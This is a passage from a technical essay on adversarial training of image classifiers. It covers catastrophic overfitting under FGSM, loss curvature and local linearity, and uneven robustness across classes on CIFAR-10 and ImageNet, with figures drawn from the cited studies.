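A very small network can collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer of four filters, where a filter is a small set of weights applied at every position in the image. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. Its output on a clean image was mostly negative, so most of the ReLUs after it were off, but a little noise switched nearly half of them on. For example, if 10 of 1,000 positions are active on the clean image and 500 are active after the noise,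 the cosine between the gradients at the clean and noisy images is at most 10/√(10 × 500), or 0.14, when all positions have equal weight. Setting this filter to zero raised the network's gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't identify any such filter in deep networks.

### Why does the surface start to bend?

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because it exposes the network to perturbations from the whole box, whereas plain FGSM produces only perturbations at the corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner. The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety inside the box isn't necessary.

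They argue that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. With a step of 10/255 and clipping at 8/255, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255, and a straight-line prediction is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did as well as the random start (45.4% and 45.6%) when both runs stopped before any collapse. The random start only delays the problem, since training with it still failed at ε = 10/255. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) likewise attributes the benefit of noisy training images to better local linearity rather than more varied data.

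Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the way, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so minimizing the loss does almost nothing to reverse the change.

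Images with the smallest clean margins failed first, and images failed in a partly similar order on a second, independently trained network (rank correlation 0.48). The collapse did not show up at all in weak tests. Under PGD with three steps of 2/255, accuracy appeared to rise to 86%.

To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. This worked in every run of a modified training method, which had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset. But it doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where Pan says the weights drift persistently in one direction. Random drift along a flat part of the training loss therefore can't fully explain the collapse in the method where Pan measured it.

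*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a weakness in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern. On this view, the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation as a trigger. This would explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy, since the perturbation depends on the true label and can reveal it.

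Whichever explanation is right, an early warning takes little extra computation. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used to make each training example with the gradient at the finished example, both of which training already computes. In one run, the cosine similarity between the two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

### Straight and shallow

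After a collapse, the loss is sharply curved and the network is fragile, which seems to contradict the idea that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) reject this 2014 hypothesis on similar grounds in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally, then for 20 more epochs on DeepFool examples, which greatly reduced the curvature of the loss. At ε = 4/255, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 61.0% under FGSM and from 0.2% to 56.9% under 20-step PGD, so a single step did nearly as much damage as twenty to the more robust network.

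One experiment tested whether lower curvature causes robustness by adding to ordinary training a penalty on changes in the gradient over a short distance. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 was 36.3%, compared with zero for normal training and 43.7% for adversarial training. Straightening the loss therefore provides most of the robustness gained from adversarial training, though clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%.

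Their theory explains why curvature hurts if the slope stays the same. Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the label changes, the gradient has length g, and the loss curves upward along the gradient at rate ν. The shortest perturbation that changes the label then has length

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With c = g = 1, this distance is close to 1 when ν is near zero and 0.5 when ν is 4. An upward bend brings the boundary closer than it would be with the slope alone.

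The slope matters as well, and this is what reconciles the two views. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, proved that for any allowed perturbation δ,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇ₓL| + γ

Here γ is the largest gap anywhere in the box between the actual loss and the straight-line prediction. The first term depends on the slope and can be as large as ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A linear function can be steep or shallow. In the earlier example, if a margin of 4 falls steadily by 2 for each 1/255, a step of 8/255 more than eliminates it. If the margin falls by only 0.25 for each 1/255, the same step leaves half of it. FGSM is the best attack in both cases, but it succeeds only in the first.

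The 2014 hypothesis is about the logits, while Qin and colleagues measure the loss, which can be strongly curved even when the logits are linear. For the digit with a clean margin of 4.9, the sign step would raise the loss from 0.007 to 0.08 if the loss were linear. The loss actually rises to 4.91, so γ is 4.83, even though the classifier is exactly linear.

If the loss is nearly linear around an image and low at the image itself, its slope must be shallow, because cross-entropy can't be negative. Let s be ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, and let γ be the most the loss differs from its linear approximation within the box of allowed perturbations. A full sign step that decreases the linear approximation lowers it by s, so the actual loss there is at most L(x) − s + γ. Since the loss can't be below zero, s is at most L(x) + γ, and the loss anywhere in the box is at most 2(L(x)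 + γ). If L(x) and γ are both 0.1, the loss can't exceed 0.4. The label can change only if the loss reaches at least 0.69, so no allowed perturbation can change the label of that image.

This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that penalising γ alone made networks robust, although penalising the slope as well worked better on ImageNet. They also found that during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 when the training attack took one or two steps and around 0.1 when it took four or more.

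Their penalty on both terms also made robustness depend less on the attack used. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a network trained with the penalty had 54.2% accuracy under a weak iterative attack and 51.1% under the stronger MultiTargeted attack. For a comparable adversarially trained network, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.8%.

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, penalises changes in the gradient's direction within the box and ignores the gradient's length. This keeps the FGSM step accurate, so that training on FGSM examples can reduce the slope. The penalty alone wouldn't make a network robust, since the gradient of a two-class linear model never changes direction, however fragile the model is. With GradAlign, FGSM training avoided collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, though it took about three times as long.

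### Which confusions survive?

FGSM and PGD do similar damage to networks after successful adversarial training, so the wrong labels PGD produces are better evidence about FGSM for these networks than for ordinary ones.

Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 20 steps of untargeted PGD. The network still classified 71.9% of ships correctly, but only 21.2% of cats. The errors were concentrated among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs, which are all the CIFAR-10 animals except horses. Zhi and colleagues attribute this to the classes being similar in meaning, and note that cats also lie near dogs, birds and deer on a two-dimensional map of an ordinary network's internal features.

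Some of these confusions exist before any attack. In their tests, standard adversarial training left the worst class with a clean accuracy of 65.4%. Changing the training can still make a class more robust despite its similarity to others. Zhi and colleagues trained another network to minimise the average loss over the classes plus a penalty that grows with the spread of the class losses, which gives the hardest classes more weight. Under AutoAttack, accuracy on the worst class rose from 18.8% to 32.3%, while average accuracy fell from 47.0% to 46.6%. Hou and colleagues reweighted similar pairs of classes for the same purpose.

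Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured how error rates differed between ImageNet classes under 40 steps of PGD with ε = 0.03. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average error of 94.1%, with a standard deviation across classes of 4.7 points. After adversarial training, the average fell to 70.3% and the standard deviation rose to 15.8 points. Part of the rise in standard deviation is a ceiling effect, because classes can't differ much when nearly every image is misclassified. The ordinary network might show larger differences at a smaller ε.

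A version with extra labels for the type of image alteration had an average error of only 32.7%, with almost the same spread between classes. That figure needs checking with stronger attacks, because it implies 67% accuracy, whereas Qin and colleagues reported 47% on ImageNet, at about half the ε, as the best result in 2019.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured how much each internal feature contributes to a class's logit, then compared these contributions between classes. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks relied on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, which may help explain why similar classes remain confusable. This reliance grew until robustness peaked at epoch 108 of 200, then declined as robustness on test images fell.

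Wei and colleagues argue that shared features help because they rule out all the other classes. Wheels, for example, are evidence against "cat" and "ship", but they can't separate a car from a truck. If an attack suppresses the features that only cars have and leaves the wheels, "truck" is the likely wrong label. This would produce errors between similar classes even in a network that has become much harder to fool.

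These errors can be consistent with the more even mix of neighbouring classes that Paiton and colleagues found after adversarial training, because the two studies count different things. A confusion matrix records one label per image, the one where the attack ends. The boundary study counts up to 50 directions per photograph and weights them equally, however far away the boundary is.

Suppose that for each of ten photographs of cats, the closest boundary is with "dog", and the boundaries in the other 49 directions are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. An attack that finds the closest boundary would make the network label every cat a dog, even though the mix of classes across all 50 directions would have almost the highest possible entropy. Many of the more distant boundaries probably also lie outside the box that PGD can search.

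The boundary study also left out any cats that its networks already mistook for dogs, whereas the confusion matrix covers the whole test set.

An even mix could also consist entirely of animals. If the entropy for cats after adversarial training was computed with base-2 logarithms, it equals that of an even mix of about four classes, which could be the dogs, birds, deer and frogs in the confusion matrix. If it was computed with natural logarithms, the mix has about seven classes and must include some vehicles. Counting only the class in each photograph's closest direction would give a fairer comparison with the confusion matrix.
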